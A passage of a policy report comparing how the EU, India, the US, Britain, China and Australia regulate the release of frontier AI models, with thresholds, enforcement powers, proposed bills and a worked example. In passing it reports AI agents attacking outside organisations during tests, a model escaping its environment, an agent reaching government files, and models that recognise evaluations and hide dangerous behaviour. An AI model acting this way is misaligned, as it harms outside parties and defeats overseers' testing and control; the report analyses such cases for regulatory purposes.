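Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to process the text, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

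For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
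| 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

Training the first model on 13% more text would change its legal status, although nobody would expect its abilities to change suddenly. The third model has the same score as the first but half as many parameters, so it costs roughly half as much to run, and many more people could use it as a result. The formula also leaves out the quality of the data and the skill of the developer.

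The approximation covers only the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute. If the developer of the first model used another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, the total would pass the threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission also counts a larger model's compute when deciding whether a smaller version made by distillation (training on the larger model's answers) is general-purpose.

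The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that a model above it does not pose such a risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. The Commission also mentions capability tests, user numbers and access to tools. It could therefore designate the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would first need to find evidence that the model was dangerous.

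The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and is currently reviewing it. Raising the threshold would exempt models that have fallen behind the frontier, but could also exempt capable new models that need less compute.

### From notification to release

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. It does not define how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. A company that follows the Code's safety and security chapter releases a model roughly as follows.

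1. *Notification.* The company tells the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. It can include arguments against the classification.
2. *Framework.* It writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.
3. *Evaluation.* It tests the model for at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Qualified outsiders must also evaluate it, unless a comparable model has already proved safe enough or the company searches for suitable evaluators and cannot find any.
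4. *Decision.* The company compares the results with its own risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. *Model report.* It sends the AI Office a report on the tests, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead.
6. *Release.* The company puts the model on the market without waiting for a reply.

A company planning a training run of 10^26 FLOP knows before the run begins that it will exceed the threshold. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells providers to take this first step, notification, when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model months before its release, while California has no right to be told about it during training.

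The model report is due much later, by the time of release, and a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore not receive the full report until customers have been using the model for three weeks. Unlike the testing agreements in Britain and the United States, the Code does not ask companies to give officials the model itself before release.

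### Who sets the risk tiers

The company sets the risk tiers and the acceptance criteria, which are the rules for deciding how much risk is tolerable. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must also justify its criteria and leave a safety margin.

The fixed list of four risks may be the Code's most useful addition, because a company can no longer avoid a difficult subject by leaving it out of its own framework. Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the Code requires the company to assess that risk.

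A company can still set an undemanding tier. Suppose one company treats a model as unacceptable if it can break into a typical office network, and another only if it can shut down a national power grid. Both tiers are measurable and concern capabilities, and both could be beyond what the current model can do. The Code requires the second company to justify its choice but does not specify which tier is right. To challenge that choice, the AI Office would have to object to the company's reasoning, since the company has not missed any fixed score.

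Under the Code, a company that follows its framework must also stop developing, releasing or using a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable. This requirement resembles the promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. If Anthropic still follows the Code, it has kept a version of that promise in Europe, although it decides what "acceptable" means.

### Who signed the Code

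Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The original list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

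A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. For example, it might submit its existing safety framework and explain how that covers each duty. The Commission has warned that it may send such companies more requests for information, because it will know less about their practices.

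Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. The 2026 regulation states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. A signatory can more easily explain to the AI Office how it complies, but the Office can still find that it broke Article 55. For Meta, refusing to sign mostly means extra correspondence, at least until the Commission rejects a company's alternative way of complying.

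### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Two sets of requests in August, and requests to OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October |
| Evaluate a model, if necessary with outside experts | 92 | None |
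| Request safeguards, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | None |
| Impose fines | 101 | None |

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including the source code. This is the only part of the rules for general-purpose models that lets the regulator run its own tests, and it needs staff who can do so. The 2026 regulation calls for more permanent technical experts at the AI Office, but leaves their number to the EU's budget negotiations.

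Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, possibly after a dialogue with the provider. The provider can be fined for refusing, so the word "request" is misleading.

Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

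The AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these systems, the 2026 regulation lets the Office inspect the company's premises in the EU, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. The Office must publish its main decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalties. These powers enforce the Act's rules on systems, so the model report is still not an application for approval.

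### How the Commission has used them

The first contacts were informal. On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' attacks on outside organisations before making the incidents public. According to TVN24's Polish news report *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, the officials expected more details and would consider a formal follow-up.

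The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

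The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. This shows that the Office is willing to pursue companies that ignore it, though these cases concerned copyright and transparency, where a missing document is easy to spot.

It is not entirely clear whether the recipients had to answer. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline a "simple" request about an AI system, though it risks a fine if it replies with false information. However, Mondaq describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding. Even if answering was optional, few large developers would want to refuse a regulator they had only begun to deal with.

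In October, Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked for information on "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The August letters covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing those. However, Punto Informatico links the requests to advice from the Commission's scientific panel, which met on 9 October. If that is right, they were new requests, separate from the August letters.

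Constantin (2026) calls the step an investigation in *AI must remain under human direction*. The Commission has confirmed only a request for information, which it can make without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because the Office otherwise relies heavily on what companies report about themselves.

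### Does the Act apply to models in testing?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic exposed a dispute about the Act's scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that attacks an outside company during a test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

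Under the official's interpretation, the Act would apply to a company that built a weak test environment only after the environment failed, when the company could no longer prevent the harm. The interpretation also seems to add a condition that Article 2(8) does not contain.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. The exclusion is also harder to invoke if the model that misbehaved was already on sale. The question remains open, however, because a court could read "development" as covering only the earlier development of models that later reach the market.

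The Commission may not need to win the argument about testing soon. It asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and both companies already have duties in these areas for the models they sell in Europe. It can collect the answers under those duties and leave the argument until it wants to impose a fine. A fine for the July incidents would also be difficult to impose because they happened before the enforcement powers took effect.

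### Strict regulation or supervised self-assessment?

The Act sets statutory duties that a developer cannot rewrite and backs them with strict penalties. Fines grow with the size of the company, and the Commission can have a model removed from a very large market. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and reports from companies that follow the Code. The public sees much less, because the Code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Act protects the trade secrets that companies give to the Commission.

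The Act is much less strict about the decision to release. On both routes, the company normally assesses its own product, so "supervised self-assessment" is the more accurate description. So far, the supervision has consisted mostly of letters. An outside body must approve some biometric systems and some regulated products, but no official has to approve a frontier model.

Self-certification can work when someone else writes the standards, as NHTSA does for American cars. Europe's high-risk route could work similarly once its technical standards are ready. For frontier models, however, the companies still write the most important part of the standard themselves.

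The main test of the Act would be a dispute over acceptable risk. If the AI Office thought a company had released a model too early, the company could reply that it had followed its framework, which the Office had received without objecting. The Office would then have to prove that the framework itself fell short of Article 55. It would have a stronger case if it had objected to weak risk tiers when it received the framework, while the model was still in development.

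## Permission before release and the power to block it

A law can forbid the release of a model until an official agrees, or it can allow the release unless an official or a court intervenes. Drug approval in the United States follows the first design, and the European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn follows the second. Either design can keep a model off the market, but only the second allows its release while nobody is sure whether it should be available. In this section, "release" means making a model available to anyone outside its developer.

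### India's two-week permission rule

In March 2024, India tried requiring permission before release. Google's chatbot Gemini had answered a journalist's question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister for information technology, called the answer a violation of Indian law. National elections were approaching, and Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) places the requirement in a wider campaign of scrutiny of foreign technology companies.

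On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It required anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet" to have the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and to label the output as possibly wrong. Platforms were to comply at once and report to the ministry within 15 days.

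The advisory didn't specify a test, application form, responsible office, deadline for a reply or ground for refusal. It also didn't define "unreliable", which could have covered every language model, since they all make mistakes. China's filing rules, by contrast, specify which questions a company should ask its model and how many answers must pass.

The advisory's legal force was just as unclear. The ministry "advised" and "requested" platforms to comply, yet wrote that they "must" have permission and reminded them that breaking the underlying law could lead to prosecution. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) points out that an advisory has no statutory force in India and that this one cited no power to demand prior approval.

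Chandrasekhar tried to fix the rule through social media posts. On 4 March he wrote that it applied only to "significant platforms", which exempted start-ups. He then wrote that permission was a way for platforms to protect themselves from liability for unlawful content. Sinha could find no law that let the government offer such protection. If permission did offer it, excluding small companies was also odd.

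The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the platforms' reports were due. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, the new version dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reports that the new version went to the same eight large platforms as the first, including Google for Gemini and Microsoft for OpenAI's models.

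The law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, attributes the revision to ambiguities in the first text. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. Withdrawing the text quickly did limit the damage, but officials would have found most of its gaps before issuing it if they had tried to write the application form.

### The proposals compared

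In the United States, members of Congress and one developer have proposed federal laws that would go further than the states' disclosure laws. Australia is considering a law of its own.

| Proposal | Who measures | Who can stop a release | Who has to prove what | What review is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The law itself, if the developer stays out of testing | The developer must take part and hand over materials | None in the bill |
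| FRONTIER Act | Evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses and the developer hires | The commerce secretary | The secretary must show adequate evidence of imminent risk | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final |
| Senate draft | Undecided | The government, to an undecided extent | Developers may have to prove reasonable precautions | A federal court |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside testers | Undecided | Developers must meet federal standards | Undecided |
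| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | The department must persuade the judge | The judge decides before the block begins |
| Australian proposal | Independent evaluators | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to a permission rule. Nobody could release a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The developer would have to hand over the model's code, weights and training data on request. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's $1 million is a maximum.

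The department would run classified tests, attack the model as a skilled adversary would, and give the developer a formal report. The tests would cover dangers ranging from loss of control to "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. But the bill contains no passing score and no step at which an official approves the release, so, read literally, it would let a developer that cooperated fully release the model immediately after receiving an alarming report.

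It also sets no deadline for finishing a test and no clear limit on requests for material. A slow or hostile department could therefore delay a release without refusing it, and the developer could object only under general administrative law. The bill provides no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), which makes slow testing more likely.

The same commentary calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would become an active one. The bill's text partly supports that prediction. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The testing would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

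### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had published in June, two days after Trump signed the order that set up a review without licensing power. The bill would leave release lawful by default and give the commerce secretary an emergency power to stop it.

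Its heaviest routine duties would fall on developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, to assess the developer's safety practices at least every six months. To get a licence, an organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the under secretary would have to find adequate.

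The evaluator would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is unusual because a very useful model could pass with more risk than one of little use. If the evaluator found the safeguards inadequate, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to make the recommended fixes, but the under secretary's rules could.

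An evaluator that saw an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, internal use or even development, and could do so without warning.

1. *Day 0.* The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once.
2. *By day 10.* The developer may ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must hand over the evidence and show that it is adequate.
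3. *By day 40.* The secretary rules on the developer's objection.
4. *By day 45.* The provisional order lapses unless a final order, with written findings, has replaced it.
5. *After the final order.* The developer may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Either side can appeal.
6. *By day 135.* The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it on fresh findings.

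The secretary therefore has the burden of proof but also judges, at the hearing, whether he has met it. A developer could lose 45 days before a court considered anything except a constitutional claim, which is a long time in an industry where OpenAI replaced its best model after 69 days. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer might never get a court to review it.

Even so, the bill would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department's letter gave no reason. It would require every order to state its basis and final orders to be published. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that limit by citing another reason, such as foreign access, and the developer would then have to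 convince a court that the reason was a pretext.

In exchange, the bill would override much state law. Its sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, so California's public nuisance case against OpenAI could probably continue. The June draft would have limited the override to three years, but the July bill has no such limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already objected that the June draft turned a floor under state law into a "federal ceiling".

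### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's bill would require the government to get a judge's order before it could stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. As reported, that list leaves out nuclear and chemical weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. SB 53 uses similar figures, but only to define which risks a developer must report on.

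Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, as in the House bill. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

If the department had needed a judge's approval to take Fable 5 offline, it would have had to explain its reasons first. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a rule, and so does the public, which learned little about those reasons in June. But the model would stay available while the judge considered the request. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the wait might be longer in a dispute over a model's hacking ability, where the evidence is rarely simple.

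Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's reported terms are indeed weaker than the act's on the power to block a release.

### The Senate's unfinished work

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The bill would also let the government block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

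The burden of proof on developers could be heavier in the Senate than in the House. Negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If a company had to produce this evidence before release, it would be close to needing permission, whereas a demand made only afterwards would work more like a tax audit. The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts.

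Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of these talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles she published on 7 October. Under them, the standards agency NIST would write safety standards, government and outside testers would test models continuously, and auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested that national security experts should test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators.

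This is the only American proposal of the five that clearly puts a public body in charge of writing the standard models must meet. But the aide said the means of enforcement would emerge in later discussions, so nobody can yet tell whether a failed test would stop a release.

### Australia's proposal

Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier developers operating there to let independent evaluators examine their models and to report incidents to the government quickly. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* that officials had cited an OpenAI agent's access to government files linked to an old Medicare portal as proof that voluntary rules were not enough.

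The article is weak evidence for the details because it comes from a small news site and confuses the White House's 30-day access period with the testing done by NIST's centre. It also leaves out who would choose the evaluators and whether the government could act on a bad result. A duty to admit an evaluator does not by itself delay a release, so Australia's rule, as reported, would belong with the laws that allow release by default.

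### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law when last reported, and the American bills among them had two months or less left before they expired.

| Proposal | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees on 23 July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
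| Cantwell's principles | Published on 7 October 2026, without bill text |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating among lawmakers on 16 October 2026 |
| Australian proposal | Awaiting further work in parliament on 11 November 2026 |

The dates for the two introduced bills come from LegiSletter's *S. 2938* and LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By mid-October, Congress had passed no AI law and had left for the midterm elections. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. As of December 2026, the sponsors have only weeks left and will very probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

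### What a default is worth

A simple calculation shows when holding a model back is worth the cost. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous model is released, and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Holding is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to p > D / (D + H).

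Suppose D is $100 million, an invented figure, and H is $1 billion, the damage figure in the House bill and Anthropic's draft. The break-even chance is then 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. If the chance of harm is higher than that, society is better off waiting, even if the model is probably safe.

| Cost of holding back a safe model | Harm from a dangerous one | Hold if the chance of danger exceeds |
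|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | 9% |
| $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |

The break-even chance also depends on the length of the delay. If a 90-day hold costs $100 million, a 13-day hold like the one on GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $14 million, and the break-even chance falls to 1.4%. That supports the House bill's proposal for a short provisional order based on preliminary evidence. But the formula applies only if the hold prevents the harm, and a short hold does that only if someone can find and fix the danger in time.

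Estimating p is the hard part. Suppose the test results are consistent with any value from 3% to 20%. The developer can't show that p is below 9%, and the government can't show that it is above 9%. The model is therefore held back if the developer has the burden of proof and released if the government has it. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for frontier models, the outcome depends on who has that burden.

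Nobody who might make the estimate is neutral. The developer knows the model best, but it bears most of the loss from a delay and would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. Officials tend to favor delay, because people blame them for a catastrophe and seldom notice a benefit that arrived late. The FRONTIER Act would start with an evaluator hired by the developer and then let the secretary make a separate judgment. Anthropic would add a judge, who is more independent than either but has to learn the subject from them.

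### Why "imminent" asks for more

A 10% chance that a model will cause a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year is above the 9% line, but few judges would call such an attack imminent. "Imminent" normally describes something about to happen, while the calculation doesn't account for when the harm would occur and can favour holding a model back even if harm is improbable.

If a judge read "imminent" to mean that a catastrophe must be more likely than not, a model with a 30% chance of causing $1 billion in harm would stay on the market. Its expected harm would be $300 million, while the expected cost of holding it back would be $70 million.

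The House bill may set a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster can be some way off. A dangerous model that anyone can use today might then qualify. But a court could decide that Congress must have meant something stricter by "imminent", because otherwise the word would add nothing.

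Whichever reading is correct, a model could fail the evaluator's test and still be lawful to sell. The evaluator weighs benefits against risks, much like the calculation above, but the secretary can block a model only when harm is imminent. That high bar makes sense for an order that takes effect without warning and before any court has reviewed it, but less sense when such an order is the only way to stop a model that an evaluator has had six months to study.

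### Objections to licensing

Critics of requiring permission usually complain about delay. China's filing takes two to five months, and a similar wait in the United States could last longer than a model stays at the frontier. Defenders who need the new model to find flaws in their own software would also have to wait. A legislature can limit the delay by setting a deadline, as American law does for clinical trials, but then a model is approved by default if the agency doesn't respond in time. An agency as poorly funded as NIST's testing centre would let many models through because it ran out of time.

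There are also reasonable fears that licensing could leave the regulator dependent on the industry for expertise, or let politicians reward their friends. But politicians can intervene without a licensing law, as the White House did in 2026 when it approved OpenAI's customers one at a time. A statute can at least require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. To guard against industry capture, the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to prove their independence and Congress's auditors to report on it every year, although the developer would still choose which licensed evaluator to hire.

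Weak tests are a more serious problem. Mills cites research by OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator Apollo Research in which models recognised that they were being tested and hid dangerous behaviour. A licence based on such a test could give customers false confidence. The reply is that a government also needs evidence to block a model, so bad tests weaken both designs. Licensing would keep safe models back, while a power to block would let dangerous ones out. Still, officials who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones would refuse or approve nearly everything. Licensing is therefore easier to defend for a danger that testers can already measure fairly well, such as hacking, than for "unreliable" AI in general.

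Finally, permission requirements are easier for large companies, which can afford lawyers, evaluators and months of waiting. Indian start-ups complained in 2024 that the permission rule "kills startups trying to build something in the field". In the United States, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. The House bill's $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds answer most of these objections, since they would spare nearly every start-up from the six-monthly assessments. But a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would then have no licensed evaluator checking its safeguards. The secretary's emergency power would still cover that company if it had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, but the secretary could act only after somebody had noticed the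 danger.

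## One model at every gate, and what all the gates miss

Suppose an American company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains a language model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is very good at finding flaws in software, and it follows the content rules of every country where the company does business. The company wants to offer it as a public chatbot in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. In this section, "release" means opening the chatbot to the public or, in one variation, publishing the model's weights.

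The model's training compute is twenty times the EU's threshold and twice California's. The company's revenue is enough to make it a large developer in California, but only a fifth of the $5 billion at which the FRONTIER Act would require regular outside assessments.

### Through the six gates

In China, the company files its test report, question bank and keyword list with the internet regulator. Apple's filings suggest that a foreign company can get through this process. The model passes because none of the 31 risks in the national standard concerns hacking. The public learns the chatbot's name, the company behind it, its location and the date of filing.

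The European Commission hears about the model much earlier. A run this large will pass 10^25 FLOP, so the company should notify the Commission before training begins. If the company follows the Code of Practice, it must also test for cyberattack risk and bring in outside evaluators, though the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can have the model withdrawn later and fine the company up to 3% of its turnover, about $30 million.

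Britain's AISI would probably measure the model's hacking ability best, because it has cyber ranges built for the purpose. It gets access to the model only if the company agrees and, judging by the events of September 2026, the White House doesn't object. It may publish its findings some weeks after launch.

The American federal review is the hardest to predict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the unpublished framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. A month later, one source summed up the definition for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as "you know what I mean". The White House had shown the final text to selected companies but had not let them photograph it, so they were working largely from memory. A company with $1 billion in revenue may not have been among them. If it takes part in the review,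 the agencies would like a version close to the one it plans to release, which they would keep in a high-security environment with detailed access logs.

California requires the company to publish its safety framework and, by the day of release, a transparency report. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, or 0.1% of the company's revenue.

The last gate is the company's own framework, so the outcome depends on who trained the model. Under OpenAI's rules, strong hacking skills could put the model at the High or Critical level, while Anthropic's rules have no separate threshold for hacking.

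| Check | China | EU | Britain | US federal review | California | Own framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company submit? | Test report, questions, keywords | Notice, framework, model report | The model, if it agrees | The model, if it agrees | Summaries of internal-use risk | Test results, to its leaders |
| Who can say no before release? | Internet regulator | The company | The company | On paper, the company | The company | The company's leaders |
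| Under what instrument? | Agency rules | EU regulation and voluntary code | Voluntary agreement | Executive order | State statute | Company policy |
| What if nobody acts? | No release | Release | Release | Release | Release | No release |
| Who can stop it afterwards? | Internet regulator | The Commission | The company | Commerce Department, if export law allows | A court, under older laws | The company's leaders |
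| Who writes the metric? | State bodies, with companies | The company, for four fixed risks | AISI | NSA and other agencies | The company | The company |
| Who runs it? | The company or a hired firm | The company and outside evaluators | AISI | Federal agencies | The company | The company, sometimes with outsiders |
| Who sees the full results? | Company and regulator | Company and AI Office | Company and AISI | Agencies; the company "as appropriate" | The company | The company |
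| Who can change it? | State bodies | The company, with reasons | AISI | NSA and other agencies | The company, with reasons | The company |
| Is the rule public? | Yes | Yes | No pass mark exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the result public? | Only that the service has filed | A summary, if needed | Sometimes | No | A summary | Usually a summary |
| Are the reasons public? | No | A summary, if needed | No official decision to explain | No | In part | In part |
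| Is there an appeal? | Under general law | In court | No official decision to appeal | None in the order | In court, against a penalty | No |

Only two of the gates require approval before the chatbot is released. One is controlled by the Chinese regulator, which does not test for hacking, and the other by the company's leaders, who earn money from a release. So the chatbot can reach the public in all four places without any official having to decide that its main danger, its hacking ability, is acceptable.

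### Open weights and internal use

Now suppose the company instead publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, or uses the model only for its own research.

| Gate | Weights published | Used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| China | Applies to whoever builds a public service in China on the model | Stops |
| EU | Applies, but nobody can recall the copies | Disputed |
| Britain | AISI can download and test the model without permission | By invitation only |
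| US federal review | Stops | No release for a review to precede |
| California | Applies | Framework and confidential summaries only |
| Own framework | Applies, but online filters no longer protect the model | Applies if the company's rules cover internal use |

The federal exemption for open models is the strangest result. The order's text in the Federal Register doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but Axios reports that the framework excludes open ones and explicitly leaves them unrestricted once released. Another report limited the exemption to lower-cost models. A company could therefore avoid the review by releasing its model openly, the one kind of release it can never undo. Few would do so for that reason alone, since they would be giving away the product. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending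 the framework to open-weight models.

Such an extension would have to include testing the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them from a downloaded copy. The burden would fall mainly on open developers, who would face a delay and perhaps pressure not to publish, and on the researchers and small companies that depend on their models.

Open weights help testers in one way, because a government institute can test the model without the developer's invitation, although by then everyone else has the model too. The American centre recently tested Chinese models this way and published its assessments.

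Even fewer checks apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The company's own rules remain, and California requires it to follow them and to submit summaries to the state, which the public can't see. In Europe, the checks that apply depend on whether the Act's reference to risks from "development" covers a model that never goes on sale.

### Where authority and measurement sit together

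In China, the state writes the test, the company runs it, and the state decides whether the model may be released. Under a safety framework, the company does all three. AISI can measure a danger but cannot act on the result, while the Commission can act but relies mostly on the company's measurements.

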